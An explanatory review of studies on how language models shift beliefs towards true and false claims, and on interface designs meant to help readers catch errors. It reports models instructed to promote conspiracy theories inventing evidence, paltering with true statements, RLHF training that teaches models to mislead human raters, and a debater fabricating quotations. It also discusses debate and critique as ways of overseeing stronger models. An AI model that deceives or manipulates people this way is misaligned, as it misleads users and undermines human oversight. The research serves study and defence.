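Readers who cannot check an explanation may not be able to tell whether it is true. In most experiments that compared true and false claims, language models shifted readers' beliefs about as far towards the false claims as towards the true ones. True claims were more persuasive mainly when the model declined to argue for the false claim, or when readers were already confident of the right answer.

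### Measuring the truth advantage

To measure the truth advantage, the extra persuasion that comes from arguing for the true claim, a researcher can have the same model argue for Rome with some readers and for New York with others, while a control group reads no argument. Suppose all three groups start by putting the chance that Rome is farther north at 50 percent on average. This rises to 66 after the argument for Rome, falls to 42 after the argument for New York, and drifts up to 52 in the control group. Then

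effect of the true argument = (66 − 50) − (52 − 50) = 14 points

effect of the false argument = (50 − 42) + (52 − 50) = 10 points

truth advantage = 14 − 10 = 4 points

If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the effect size is 4 / 20 = 0.2. A negative effect size would mean the false argument was more persuasive. When readers choose between two answers, the truth advantage is the difference between the shares who switch.

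Without the control group, the truth advantage would seem to be 16 − 8 = 8 points. Drift distorts this difference twice, because it adds to one effect and subtracts from the other. The estimate is also imprecise, since with 100 readers in each group the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −6 to 14 points.

Ceiling effects can also distort the result. If readers already put the chance of Rome at 80 percent, the argument for New York may look stronger only because their belief in New York has more room to rise.

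### A single explanation

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested short explanations that people read once and could not question. In the study, 1,192 Americans rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system called the statement true or false, and participants could revise their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdicts, and others also saw an explanation. One false headline announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" by Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive-health organisation. The honest explanation was that the organisation had said nothing about such an event, while the deceptive one cited a nationwide bus tour.

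The preprint *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reported that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. But the researchers had not preregistered this comparison, and they counted the size of each change regardless of its direction. People who already doubt a false headline cannot move much further when an honest explanation confirms their doubt. The result may therefore reflect how far people could still move on the scale more than the strength of the false reasons. The large effect of arguments against correct answers in the experiment by Palta and colleagues has the same problem.

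Comparing explanations with verdicts alone avoids most of this difficulty. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32, so about two-thirds of the total effect came from the verdict.

Danry and colleagues also classified each explanation as logically valid or invalid. An explanation is invalid if it could be true while the verdict is false, like the winter argument. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid (p = 0.02). (In the preprint, they write that such explanations "increase" belief, but the coefficient is negative and the section's heading describes a decrease.) They conclude that teaching people logic could protect them. However, the coefficient for true headlines was also negative (−0.31, p = 0.13), and for those headlines a lower rating means the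 deception worked better. Invalid explanations may have made people more doubtful of every headline.

People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were no better at resisting deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic believed the headline slightly more after a deceptive explanation.

GPT-3, which is now very old, wrote all the explanations. To compensate for some of its weakness, the researchers had it write five honest and five deceptive explanations per statement, ranked them automatically, and checked the best ones for accuracy and logic. They kept only 28 headlines, each with one explanation of either kind. The results therefore describe selected texts, though a current model could probably write equally good ones without selection.

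These explanations came from a model told which verdict to defend. Experiments by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues and by Palod and colleagues, in which models explained their own answers, gave weak evidence that explanations of correct answers are more persuasive. One reason may be that a model's explanation of its own wrong answer can include clues to the mistake, such as figures that contradict the answer, which a model told to defend a wrong answer would leave out.

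### Conversations about conspiracy theories

A chatbot is more persuasive than a single text because people can object and get a reply. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, ran experiments on political opinions with 76,977 people in the UK. Some of them read one persuasive message of about 200 words, which moved their agreement with a policy by 6.1 points out of 100 when GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models moved agreement by 2.9 and 3.6 points more. A single message therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, so experiments with conversations probably overstate how persuasive a single explanation is.

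*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) used conversations to compare true and false persuasion directly. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75 out of 100 could take part, so that beliefs could move either way. A model then argued for the theory with half of them and against it with the other half, usually for five to ten minutes. An automatic fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false and 2 percent true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

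In the table, the truth advantage is the fall in belief minus the rise. The last column gives the share of the model's supporting claims rated false in the fact-check.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall when arguing against it | Truth advantage | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | +1.0 | 22.8% |
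| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | +6.4 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | −6.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | +9.2 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | −2.4 | 82.1% |

The prompt allowed the models to invent evidence in every row except the third. Neither difference in the first two rows is statistically significant, and the confidence intervals rule out a truth advantage of more than about one point for the first model and four points for the second. Among the newer models, Claude was more persuasive when arguing for the theories and Gemini when arguing against them. The average truth advantage of the three newer models is almost exactly zero.

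There was no control group, because in earlier studies people who discussed an unrelated topic with a model hardly changed their beliefs. If beliefs fell by one point without any argument, every truth advantage in the table would be two points too high.

The published effect sizes need careful interpretation. Costello and colleagues report the 13.6-point rise as an effect size of 1.19, which would be very large in most persuasion research. They divided the rise by the standard deviation of the initial beliefs, which was only about 11 points because they had excluded everyone with a firm opinion. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the same rise would have an effect size of 0.45.

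In the first experiment, participants also rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger, at 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84 when the model argued against the theory. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after misleading conversations and by 0.37 after accurate ones. Costello and colleagues suggest that people liked hearing confirmation of a belief they already partly held.

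### Accuracy instructions and corrections

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". The average rise in belief fell from 11.9 to 4.6 points, while arguments against the theories remained about as effective.

In 14.8 percent of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory, it did not. It often began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. In the remaining conversations, it promoted the theory and raised belief by about 7.6 points, 64 percent of its earlier effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall seven-point reduction largely to the model's failure to comply. By their figures, however, that failure accounts for only about three of those points, and weaker persuasion accounts for the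 other four.

The two groups in this comparison were recruited separately, and the second was about 11 years younger on average. But arguments against the theories worked almost equally well in both, so a general difference in how easily people changed their minds probably doesn't explain the result.

The model could still mislead people with accurate claims. It raised belief even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the first two experiments and by 5.1 points in the third. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. The winter argument works the same way, so fact-checking each sentence would reveal no errors.

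When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a conspiracy theory, without instructing it to be accurate, it tried to do so in only 21 percent of conversations. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and average belief fell by 14.0 points. This gives truth an advantage even if readers cannot tell good arguments from bad ones, but the advantage depends on which model they use.

After every misleading conversation, participants learned that the AI might have given them false information, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it started. In the second experiment, one participant's belief that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99 and then fell to 10.

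False beliefs from a model are therefore not hard to reverse, at least when, as here, the correction comes immediately and addresses the exact claims people have just read. Someone misled by a chatbot outside a study would rarely receive such a correction. The researchers had also admitted the deception, which may have produced demand effects.

### An adviser that is always wrong

False persuasion would be less of a problem if people could learn from experience which models mislead them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether they can, in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were shrunk to the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser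 instructed to defend a particular answer.

In the third experiment, with 420 students, GPT-4.5 was right about all the first four questions for some participants and wrong about all of them for others. Some participants also learned the correct answer after each question. The fifth question was one the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 percent. GPT-4.5 argued for the wrong answer to this question in every group, so the groups differed only in what had happened before. Some participants had no conversation and saw a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer. The table shows how many participants gave up their right answer on the fifth question.

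| Participants had | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversations, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hints, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hints, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, people learned to resist the bad adviser. Without it, they followed the adviser that had always been wrong in 48 percent of cases and the one that had always been right in 38 percent. This difference doesn't show that bad advisers are more persuasive, because each group had only about 50 people and the margin of error is about 20 points. But four misleading conversations had clearly not made people much more cautious. In the second experiment, which also gave no feedback, the last question was one that participants were unsure about. They adopted the always-wrong adviser's answer 89 percent of the time and the always-right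 adviser's answer 90 percent of the time.

Feedback could also make people more likely to follow bad advice. When participants had seen proof that the adviser was right four times, 67 percent followed it when it was wrong, compared with 38 percent of those who had seen no such proof. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. This comparison suggests that feedback can also raise trust, making people more likely to accept an error from a usually reliable model.

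People sometimes followed an adviser even after recognising that it was unreliable. In the first experiment, participants who received feedback rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but still adopted its answer to the last question 61 percent of the time. About 40 percent would have switched by chance because they were so unsure of that answer, but reliance again did not follow reported trust.

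Conversations persuaded more people than hints in all four comparisons. The hints contained no reasons, so the difference combines the effect of the reasons with the effect of being able to discuss them. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they may have given up their own answers more easily than they would in a decision that mattered to them.

### Why false arguments persuade

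The best-supported explanation for models' persuasiveness is that they supply a lot of information, or what looks like information. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned models one of eight persuasion strategies. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Storytelling and appeals to moral values were less persuasive than facts and evidence. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

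More information often meant less accurate information. On average, an automatic check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers rated 81 percent of the models' claims as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts and evidence, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other strategies. The researchers also estimated the effect of combining everything that made models more persuasive:

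| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Inaccurate claims | 16% | 30% |

This does not mean that falsehoods persuade better than facts, because the models may have made more mistakes as a result of producing more claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The contrast was larger in the conspiracy experiments, where Gemini and Grok made false claims about twice as often as Claude when promoting a theory but raised belief no more.

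In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with people who argue professionally or competitively. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took around 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. The researchers then coached the debaters and limited some of the models to human speed and message length. The coached debaters and the limited models were equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.0 points and a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

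The limits on speed and length also reduced the number of checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in average persuasion, and the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. If people had given credit only for accurate claims, the second figure should have been higher. But this comparison rests on only 13 averages, and persuaders who make more claims generally also make a larger number of accurate ones. The experiment also changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so it cannot prove that the claims themselves affected persuasion. In a further analysis, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

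Participants were poor at noticing when a persuader misled them. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly they felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were both associated with feeling that they had learned a lot, so asking readers whether an explanation was informative is a poor way to find out whether it was true.

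More claims may persuade people because each adds a little support, or because a longer list is more likely to include one that matters to a particular reader. People may also treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, which would be an example of the peripheral route to persuasion. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Under any of them, a model can be persuasive without being right, as long as readers cannot check its claims.

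### Where the truth does better

Readers can resist false arguments when they already know something about the question. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 cases in which a model disagreed with a participant and its track record could not have affected the result. Models persuaded people 81 percent of the time when arguing for the right answer and 71 percent when arguing for the wrong one. This gap depended on how confident people had been, on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (certain). The figures below are predictions from the researchers' statistical model.

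| Initial confidence | Persuaded of the right answer | Persuaded of the wrong answer | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90 | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

Confidence protected people against persuasion much more when they were right than when they were wrong. Confident people who were right may have known enough to see the flaw in the argument, something that people who were confident but wrong could not do. GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned a false position during a conversation, but this does not explain the link with confidence, which grew stronger when those conversations were excluded.

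This analysis was exploratory, and the protection it found is limited. The model still persuaded 60 percent of people who were right and had a confidence of 90. Only 21 percent of initial answers had a confidence of at least 90, and 45 percent of those were wrong. People usually ask a chatbot a question because they are unsure of the answer, and the truth advantage was close to zero when people were unsure.

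True arguments may also be more likely than false ones to change people's beliefs by a large amount. In the first conspiracy experiment, 16 percent of participants moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it. False persuasion more often produced small increases, as if people had concluded that the theory might have some merit. Costello and colleagues noticed this pattern only after the experiment, but found it again in the fourth one. The scale may explain part of the difference, because belief started at 55 on average, so more people could fall by 40 points than rise by 40.

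The difference was clearer in what people said they would share. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social-media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for it, that proportion rose by less than nine points, and neither increase was statistically significant. People may hesitate to repeat in public something they only half believe. An experiment that measures only private belief could therefore overestimate how far a falsehood would spread, though nobody in this experiment actually posted anything.

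Being right seems to help human persuaders more than it helps language models. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who argued for an assigned answer succeeded 65 percent of the time when it was right and 33 percent when it was wrong. For GPT-5, the figures were 78 and 63 percent. The difference between these two gaps was not statistically significant, but plausibly people are worse than models at making a convincing case for something they know to be false.

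### Outside the laboratory

Most of these effects were measured within minutes of reading, and they fade. Participants in the comparison with debaters were contacted again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to a statistically insignificant 0.4. In the earlier study of political opinions, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. A change that lasts for months is unlikely to come only from participants saying what the researchers wanted to hear, but the remaining change is small.

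Donations followed a similar pattern. In the 2026 study, people who received a request from the model to give part of a £1 bonus to a charity gave about 21 pence more than a control group. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, the researchers no longer detected any effect on their donations.

It is also unclear how often people would choose to sit through this much persuasion. The typical conversation with a persuader in the 2026 study lasted 14 minutes, and participants were paid. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages usually differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. A mediocre advertisement that millions see may therefore have more influence than a very persuasive model that nobody talks to for long.

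There are also reasons to expect larger effects. A chatbot's user has chosen to ask a question and usually wants the answer, so she is already paying attention. She may also return to the same chatbot every day, while most of these experiments involved only a few conversations. No study has yet established whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether people become harder to persuade. There is weak evidence for each possibility in the conspiracy experiments, where people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade towards either side, while those who used it often were harder to persuade.

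## How to present explanations so that readers can catch errors

Language models sound right partly because developers train them to. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. If raters like an argument for a wrong answer, training rewards it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that such training can make people approve a model's answers more often without making the answers more accurate.

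Chatbot designers can change what appears beside an answer to help readers catch errors. A good change makes readers reject more wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. Several popular changes mostly make readers more sceptical of all answers, which can leave them worse off if the model is usually right.

### Arguments for both sides

A designer can produce a two-sided explanation by asking the model why a claim is true, asking it separately why the claim is false, and showing the reader both replies. Si, Goyal and colleagues first tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), where 80 people each judged 20 claims. The claims came from a game in which players write statements to fool each other, and half were true. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote the explanations from ten Wikipedia passages per claim, and its own verdicts were right 78 percent of the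 time.

The discrimination values in the table are calculated from the published accuracy figures. An answer that matches ChatGPT's verdict counts as accepting it, even in groups that did not see the verdict.

| Participants saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | Discrimination (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
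| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its one-sided explanation did worse than people with no help. Two-sided explanations raised accuracy in those cases from 35 to 56 percent, but lowered it from 87 to 73 percent when ChatGPT was right. Both changes were statistically significant. People who read two-sided explanations were less likely to end up with ChatGPT's answer (response bias went from −0.76 to −0.23), but no better at telling when it was right (discrimination, or *d′*, hardly differed). With 16 people per group, the difference in *d′* has a margin of error of about 0.5, so the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement.

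Only the one-sided explanation stated ChatGPT's verdict, so hiding the verdict may have caused part of the change.

Participants wrote down how they had decided. In about 42 percent of cases with two-sided explanations, they compared the strength of the two arguments. In another 27 percent, both explanations supported the same answer because ChatGPT had failed to defend its assigned side. That agreement is a useful clue, but readers will rarely see it with a model that argues well for any side. Even the old ChatGPT could invent evidence. To support the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre was third in career wins, it cited Wikipedia as evidence that he was third, although he is fifth.

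The later test by Palod and colleagues, which kept the model's answer visible, gave more favourable but inconclusive results. Two-sided explanations also require more reading and can make readers doubt answers that were never in question, as happened with the everyday questions used by Palta and colleagues.

Participants who saw the Wikipedia passages instead of an explanation were about as accurate overall (73 against 74 percent), and fewer of them were misled when ChatGPT was wrong, but they took 2.5 minutes per claim instead of one. Links to sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, as Palod and colleagues note. But in another experiment, physicians gave up right answers far more often when the model's wrong answer came with a supporting source.

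### Debate between two models

In a debate, two models defend different answers and attack each other's arguments, and a judge chooses between the answers. A reader may miss the flaw in the winter argument, but pointing it out would help a model defending Rome win. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose knowledge exceeds their own.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Each debater wrote up to 150 words per round for three rounds and could quote the story. Software marked whether each quotation was genuine. For comparison, a single adviser defended one answer, which was wrong half the time. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time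 after a debate, 78 percent with a single adviser and 60 percent with no help.

The researchers also made the models more persuasive by having one model write several versions of each argument and another pick the version most likely to convince a judge. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. AI models did the judging in this part of the study, so this result is not direct evidence about people.

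The rating system that Khan and colleagues used, borrowed from chess, helps to explain the difference. If the debater for the right answer has a persuasiveness rating of *R* and the debater for the wrong answer has *W*, then

probability that the judge chooses the right answer = 1 / (1 + 10^((*W* − *R*) / 400))

The correct side has a 50 percent chance of winning when the ratings are equal and a 76 percent chance when it leads by 200 points. Only the gap matters, so adding 300 points to both ratings doesn't change the probability. Greater persuasiveness therefore helps the judge if it helps the correct side more, as it did in these debates, probably because a skilled debater on that side can find better quotations and expose real mistakes.

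With a single adviser who is equally likely to defend either answer, nobody cancels out the persuasiveness:

judge's accuracy = ½ × (share of right answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected)

If an adviser defended right and wrong answers equally often and always persuaded the judge, the judge would be correct 50 percent of the time. Khan and colleagues found that extra persuasiveness helped advisers defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. They suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending right answers, so most of the room for improvement was in defending wrong ones.

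Verified quotations may be essential to this result. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater could simply invent a story in which the wrong answer is correct. Two later experiments with people used different subjects:

| Subject | Accuracy before debate | After debate | Accuracy before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
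| Little-known technologies | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with a single adviser. Of its 68 participants, half accepted mainstream views on COVID-19 and half were sceptical. GPT-4o argued in sessions of about 11 minutes and had reference sources to cite. Participants with mainstream views were about 15 points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. Among sceptics, the advantage was under five points and not statistically significant.

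Their results also explain why a single adviser did not help on average. A right adviser persuaded 75 percent of the people who had started with the wrong answer, and a wrong adviser persuaded 51 percent of those who had started with the right one. This is a sizeable truth advantage, whereas Jones and colleagues found almost none when people were unsure. But participants started with the right answer more often than the wrong one, so there were more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct.

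In the second experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions on subjects such as supersonic aircraft. Each participant read only one debate. Accuracy rose by 16 points, a significant improvement (p = 0.028), but it had started below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The percentages imply that 92 people read these debates, so their final accuracy has a margin of error of about ten points and is not clearly better than guessing. The nine-point lead over the single adviser could also be due to chance.

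Combining several judges' answers may help more. When Carro and colleagues took majority votes among people who had each read the debate, accuracy was 62.5 percent, up from 43.1 percent before they read it. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy further.

Debate has also failed in some tests. According to Carro and colleagues, short debates did not improve accuracy in early tests on the kind of reading questions that Khan used. When judges could see all the information themselves, debate did not consistently beat answering directly. Results with AI judges are particularly uneven. In Carro's own experiments, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

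Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which debate works. One model solved programming or logic problems, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged the solution. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic improved discrimination: judges' approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they did not reject noticeably more right ones. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither was true of the two pairings that showed no benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is consistent with Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when readers can check them.

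Letting the models reply to each other made no measurable difference in that study. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit and took less computation than a full debate. A chatbot could similarly have a second model look for errors and show readers what it finds, but the study didn't test this on people, and a critic can invent errors too. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debates to train a model with an AI judge in place of human raters. Extra rounds helped a weaker judge more, but one debater routinely made up quotations in some of the transcripts, and the judge was easy to sway.

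Another option is for the models to work through their disagreement together, step by step. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this method beat debate by 6.3 percent on average for the weakest AI judges but did about 3 percent worse than debate for stronger ones.

### Warnings before a conversation

Giving readers a warning takes much less effort than setting up a debate. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested two warnings on 3,208 Americans, who then discussed a political topic with a model that tried to change their minds. The general warning was that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may present information selectively, and can be prompted to persuade or manipulate. The specific warning added which side the model would take, for example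 that "the AI was instructed to persuade you to AGREE" with the statement under discussion.

| Experiment | Warning | Effect on persuasion, in points out of 100 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing policy, GPT-4.1 | General | −1.8 | −2.9 to −0.7 |
| Fifteen political topics, Grok 4.5 | General | −3.2 | −6.5 to 0.0 |
| Fifteen political topics, Grok 4.5 | Specific | −3.5 | −6.9 to −0.1 |

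The two wordings did not differ significantly, so telling people the model's side seems to have added little. Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48 percent, with a confidence interval from 37 to 60. But they also estimate a reduction of 2.1 points, which is only a quarter of the average change of 8.4 points without a warning. The two averages weight the topics differently, and how much a warning reduces persuasion may depend on how persuasive the model was without one.

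However, regression to the mean probably produced some of the 8.4-point change, because the model argued against each person's initial view unless that view was near the middle of the scale. A warning cannot prevent regression to the mean, so the warning may have removed a larger share of the real persuasion than these figures suggest.

Trust in AI fell by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protects people from political persuasion without making them distrust AI in general. But reported trust predicts behaviour poorly. The experiments also cannot show whether the warning made people more discerning, because they used matters of opinion with reasonable arguments on both sides and did not compare true arguments with false ones. A warning that halved the effect of true and false arguments alike would also halve the effect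 of a chatbot that talks someone out of a conspiracy theory.

Telling readers whether earlier answers were right gives them more evidence for judging later ones, but experiments by Jones and colleagues showed that it can also lead them to accept an error from a usually reliable adviser. Telling the model to be accurate reduces false persuasion, although a model can still mislead with true statements.

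### Disclaimers, highlighted doubts and withheld answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three changes to the advice itself. They gave 400 people two difficult LSAT questions and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. For the LSAT questions, the advice was wrong half of the time. One group saw ordinary advice with an explanation, and the others saw one of these versions:

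- **Disclaimer.** The advice ended with a fixed reminder that began "Remember to verify this information".
- **Highlighting.** Words were red if the model had given them a probability below about 37 percent, and pink if it was below about 61 percent.
- **Withheld answer.** The text argued for an answer without stating it, so readers had to work out which one it meant.

These are the results for the LSAT questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

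| Advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination (*d′*) | Response bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | +0.13 |
| With answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | +0.07 |

All three versions led people to follow wrong advice less often, but the highlighting and withheld-answer versions also led them to follow right advice less often. Bo and colleagues conclude that such interventions reduce over-reliance but generally fail to produce better reliance. None of the three groups differed significantly from the ordinary group in accuracy after the advice.

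The disclaimer seems to be an exception, since people who saw it followed more right advice and less wrong advice. The ratio between these two rates, which the researchers used as their measure, improved significantly (p = 0.04), but this was one of many comparisons, and the disclaimer had no significant effect on the ratio for the jars. The same sentence also appeared under every answer, so it is hard to see how readers could tell from it which answers were wrong. It might have prompted them to check, but they spent about as long on the advice as the ordinary group did. People may also stop noticing a disclaimer they see every day.

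Highlighting had the clearest drawbacks. Participants rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful, and their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow it than after right ones. One likely problem is that the colours show the probability the model assigned to each next word. A model can split probability between "colder" and "chillier" while assigning high probability to a false conclusion. A plain statement of doubt is easier to understand and makes people less likely to accept the advice, but it helps only if the model expresses doubt mainly when it is wrong.

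Withholding the answer took the most time. For the jars, the time people spent on the advice, relative to the time they spent on their first estimate, was nearly twice that of the ordinary group. But many seem to have ignored the advice, since the share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91 to 67 percent.

### When more scepticism does harm

Whether making readers more sceptical helps them depends on how often the model is right, as it does for explanations that make them more accepting. If a remedy lowers acceptance of right answers by *a* percentage points and of wrong answers by *b*, and the model is right with probability *p*, the remedy does more harm than good when *p* is greater than *b* / (*a* + *b*). In the experiment by Si and colleagues, replacing one-sided explanations with two-sided ones lowered acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 21,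 so the change would do more harm than good if the model were right more than 21 / (14 + 21) = 60 percent of the time.

For a model that is right 90 percent of the time, readers would judge this share of claims correctly:

one-sided: 0.9 × 87 + 0.1 × 35 = 81.8 percent

two-sided: 0.9 × 73 + 0.1 × 56 = 71.3 percent

The remedy costs more than ten points, because readers doubt many right answers in order to catch a few wrong ones. For a model that is right 60 percent of the time, the figures are

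one-sided: 0.6 × 87 + 0.4 × 35 = 66.2 percent

two-sided: 0.6 × 73 + 0.4 × 56 = 66.2 percent

Below 60 percent, two-sided explanations do better. This break-even point is a rough estimate, because the uncertainty in the two changes allows values from about 35 to 85 percent. The same calculation with the LSAT results gives break-even points of 56 percent for highlighting and 70 percent for withholding the answer. In those cases, *p* is the model's accuracy on questions where the reader initially disagrees with it, which may be lower than its overall accuracy. The disclaimer has no break-even point because both of its effects, if real, were improvements.

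These figures treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer is *k* times as bad as rejecting a right one, the remedy is worthwhile when

*k* > (*p* × *a*) / ((1 − *p*) × *b*)

At 90 percent accuracy, *k* has to exceed (0.9 × 14) / (0.1 × 21) = 6. Two-sided explanations would then be a poor choice for quiz questions but a reasonable one for checking whether two medicines are safe to take together, where accepting a wrong answer could easily be more than six times as bad as doubting a right one. At 60 percent accuracy, *k* only has to exceed 1.

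A designer could also show the second side only when the model is likely to be wrong, as Si and colleagues suggest for retrieved passages. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 questions, and a confidence score flags ten on which it is right only half the time. Using two-sided explanations for those ten alone gains 5 × 0.21 − 5 × 0.14 = 0.35 correct judgments, whereas using them for all 100 loses about ten. The gain is small because five of the model's ten errors are among the unflagged questions, for which readers still see one-sided explanations.
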